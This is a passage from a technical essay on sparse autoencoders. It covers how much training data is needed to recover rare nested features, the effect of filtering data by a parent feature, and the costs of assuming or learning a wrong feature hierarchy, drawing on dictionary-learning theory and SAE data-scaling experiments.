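new examples. They consider this too pessimistic and expect that log M / (p^(3/2) ε) would be enough.

Neither formula covers nested features. Ruetz and Schnass assume that atoms are active almost independently of each other, that their strengths are equally likely to be positive or negative, and that the algorithm starts from a reasonably good guess. They mention atoms that tend to occur together as a topic for future work. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studies SAEs directly and proves that the best SAE recovers the true features when they are so rare that almost every input has at most one. This condition also excludes nested features, because a child always occurs with its parent.

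Few results establish how many examples it takes to find nested features. The recovery theorems of Peng and colleagues cover simple families, but they assume a nearly optimal SAE and don't give the number of examples needed to train one.

### A rare child feature

A hierarchy could help by narrowing the search for a child feature to tokens on which its parent is active. Suppose the parent is active on 1 in 10,000 tokens, and the child is active on 1% of those, or one token in a million. Collecting 1,000 examples of the child takes about a billion random tokens, but only 100,000 tokens on which the parent is active. This calculation is not a published result, and the target of 1,000 examples is arbitrary.

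The table compares this calculation with the two formulas from Ruetz and Schnass, showing only the part of each formula that depends on the child's frequency.

| Rule | Random tokens (p = 1 in a million) | Parent-active tokens (p = 1 in 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples of the child | 10⁹ | 10⁵ |
| Proved, 1/p³ | 10¹⁸ | 10⁶ |
| Expected, 1/p^(3/2) | 10⁹ | 10³ |

If the number of examples needed grows faster than 1/p, selecting only inputs on which the parent is active reduces that number by more than the factor of 10,000 in the first row. But the theorem doesn't apply to the selected inputs, because it requires every atom to be active on no more than about a sixth of the inputs, and the parent is active on all of them.

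How much compute the selection saves depends on how researchers find the parent-active tokens. If they run the network on random text and keep the tokens that activate the parent, the network still has to process a billion tokens, and only the SAE's training takes less compute. To reduce the network's compute, which is the larger share, they need to find suitable text another way. For a parent such as "virus", they could search for virology papers.

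The filter also has to keep tokens where the child feature is present. If absorption leaves the parent latent active on only 10% of the child's tokens, collecting 1,000 examples of the child takes about a million tokens on which the parent latent is active, drawn from 10 billion random tokens. If absorption is complete, the filter removes every example of the child. The first-letter experiment suggests that a linear probe trained on labelled examples of the parent would be a safer filter.

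Selection also changes which features an SAE learns. The child's prevalence rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, so by the recovery principle a much smaller dictionary may represent it. But the parent is now active on every input, so the SAE can include the parent's average contribution in its fixed offset and may never learn a latent for it. Researchers would still need to train an SAE on ordinary text to learn the parent.

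### Experiments on training data

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested how much data SAEs need. They trained four types of SAE on three language models, using 5, 25 or 50 million activation vectors, and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. They know of no earlier systematic test of this question.

Reconstruction needed less data than the latents did to stabilize. SAEs trained on 25 million vectors preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as the reference SAE trained on 500 million. Ghosh and colleagues counted a latent as recovered if its reading vector and its direction both matched those of the same latent in the reference SAE, each with a cosine similarity above 0.7. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B.

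| Training vectors | Recovered latents, batch top-k SAE | Recovered latents, ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Seibert, Kleinsteuber and colleagues (2014), in *On The Sample Complexity of Sparse Dictionary Learning*, calculated how many examples make the average reconstruction error on the training data a reliable estimate of the error on new data. This theoretical result concerns reconstruction rather than recovery, because the estimate can be reliable even if the dictionary doesn't contain the true atoms.

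Three details make the recovery figures hard to interpret. First, even SAEs trained on identical data with different seeds match only partly, so a lack of data can't explain the whole shortfall. Second, two of the three example pairs Ghosh and colleagues show have the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same weights. That would make matches more likely. Third, Ghosh and colleagues describe the number of training steps as fixed but also say that training used each selected vector once. With batches of 2,048, five million vectors would last only about 2,400 steps, compared with about 244,000 for the reference. Shorter training may therefore account for some of the apparent effect of data.

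More data did not consistently reduce absorption, and SAEs trained on less data often scored better than the reference. We would expect this if absorption comes from the training objective rather than a lack of examples.

Ghosh and colleagues also compared random selection with a method that picks vectors far from those already chosen. The second method favoured long vectors, raising the average length of the selected vectors by 29% at the smallest budget. It produced latents that a language model could describe more accurately in 79% of comparisons, but it made reconstruction worse. The experiment shows that the choice of examples matters as well as their number, though it did not include selection by parent.

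Their theorem is that, as the amount of data grows, SAEs trained on a fixed fraction of it and on all of it will eventually learn the same features. The theorem doesn't give a rate, and it assumes that only one set of features gives the lowest loss. Strictly nested features can break this assumption under a top-k rule because many different "dog" directions fit the same data equally well, as the earlier identity showed.

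### The cost of a wrong tree

If the assumed tree is only slightly wrong, it adds little error. Baraniuk and colleagues proved that when a few more coefficients are active than the decoder is set to recover, the additional error stays in proportion to the part of the signal that the decoder leaves out. If the active features do not fit the tree at all, the decoder needs on the order of k log(M/k) measurements again. Even with more measurements than that, it can only come close to the best approximation that the tree allows.

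Deep, narrow trees help the most when they are right, but they can also do the most harm when they are wrong. Suppose 64 unrelated features are active, and the assumed binary tree places them far apart on the lowest of its 17 levels. To include them all, the decoder must also include their ancestors, for a total of up to 767 features. If it can keep only 64 features, it can include at most five of the active ones. In a tree with 100 children per node and three levels below the root, the total would be at most 193.

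A wrong tree has a different effect when the dictionary is not yet known, because the researcher chooses only the tree's shape and training decides which atom goes where. *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding* (2010) learns dictionaries this way, with a penalty that applies to each node together with everything below it. *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity* (2011) reports that after such training on 50,000 small pieces of photographs, coarse patterns ended up near the root and children often looked like sharper versions of their parents.

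This flexibility makes a wrong shape less harmful, but it also makes a sensible-looking tree weak evidence that the data are nested, because training arranges the atoms to fit whatever tree it is given. The same paper reports that the hierarchy helped reconstruct individual pieces when noise was high. Reconstruction under noise is a more useful test than the tree's appearance.

### The cost of learning the tree

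Researchers could also try to learn the tree's shape. *Convex and Network Flow Optimization for Structured Sparsity* (2011) starts with a large tree and removes the branches that contribute little. The starting tree must already contain a good smaller tree. The experiments used dictionaries of at most 400 atoms.

Researchers can also train a flat dictionary and then look for nested latents in it, as Peng and colleagues did with their largest dictionary. This avoids imposing a tree, but it doesn't reduce the training data needed, because the flat dictionary has to learn the rare child latents before anyone can link them to their parents.

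Storing a tree takes little space. For 131,072 features, recording each feature's parent takes 17 bits, or about 2.2 million bits in total, while the dictionary contains hundreds of millions of numbers. Checking that the links are correct takes much more data. To be 95% confident that a child occurs without its parent less than 1% of the time, we need about 300 examples of the child, all with the parent active. If the child occurs once in a million tokens, that means running the network on about 300 million random tokens. Tokens selected because the parent is active can't replace them, since they would never show the child occurring without the parent.
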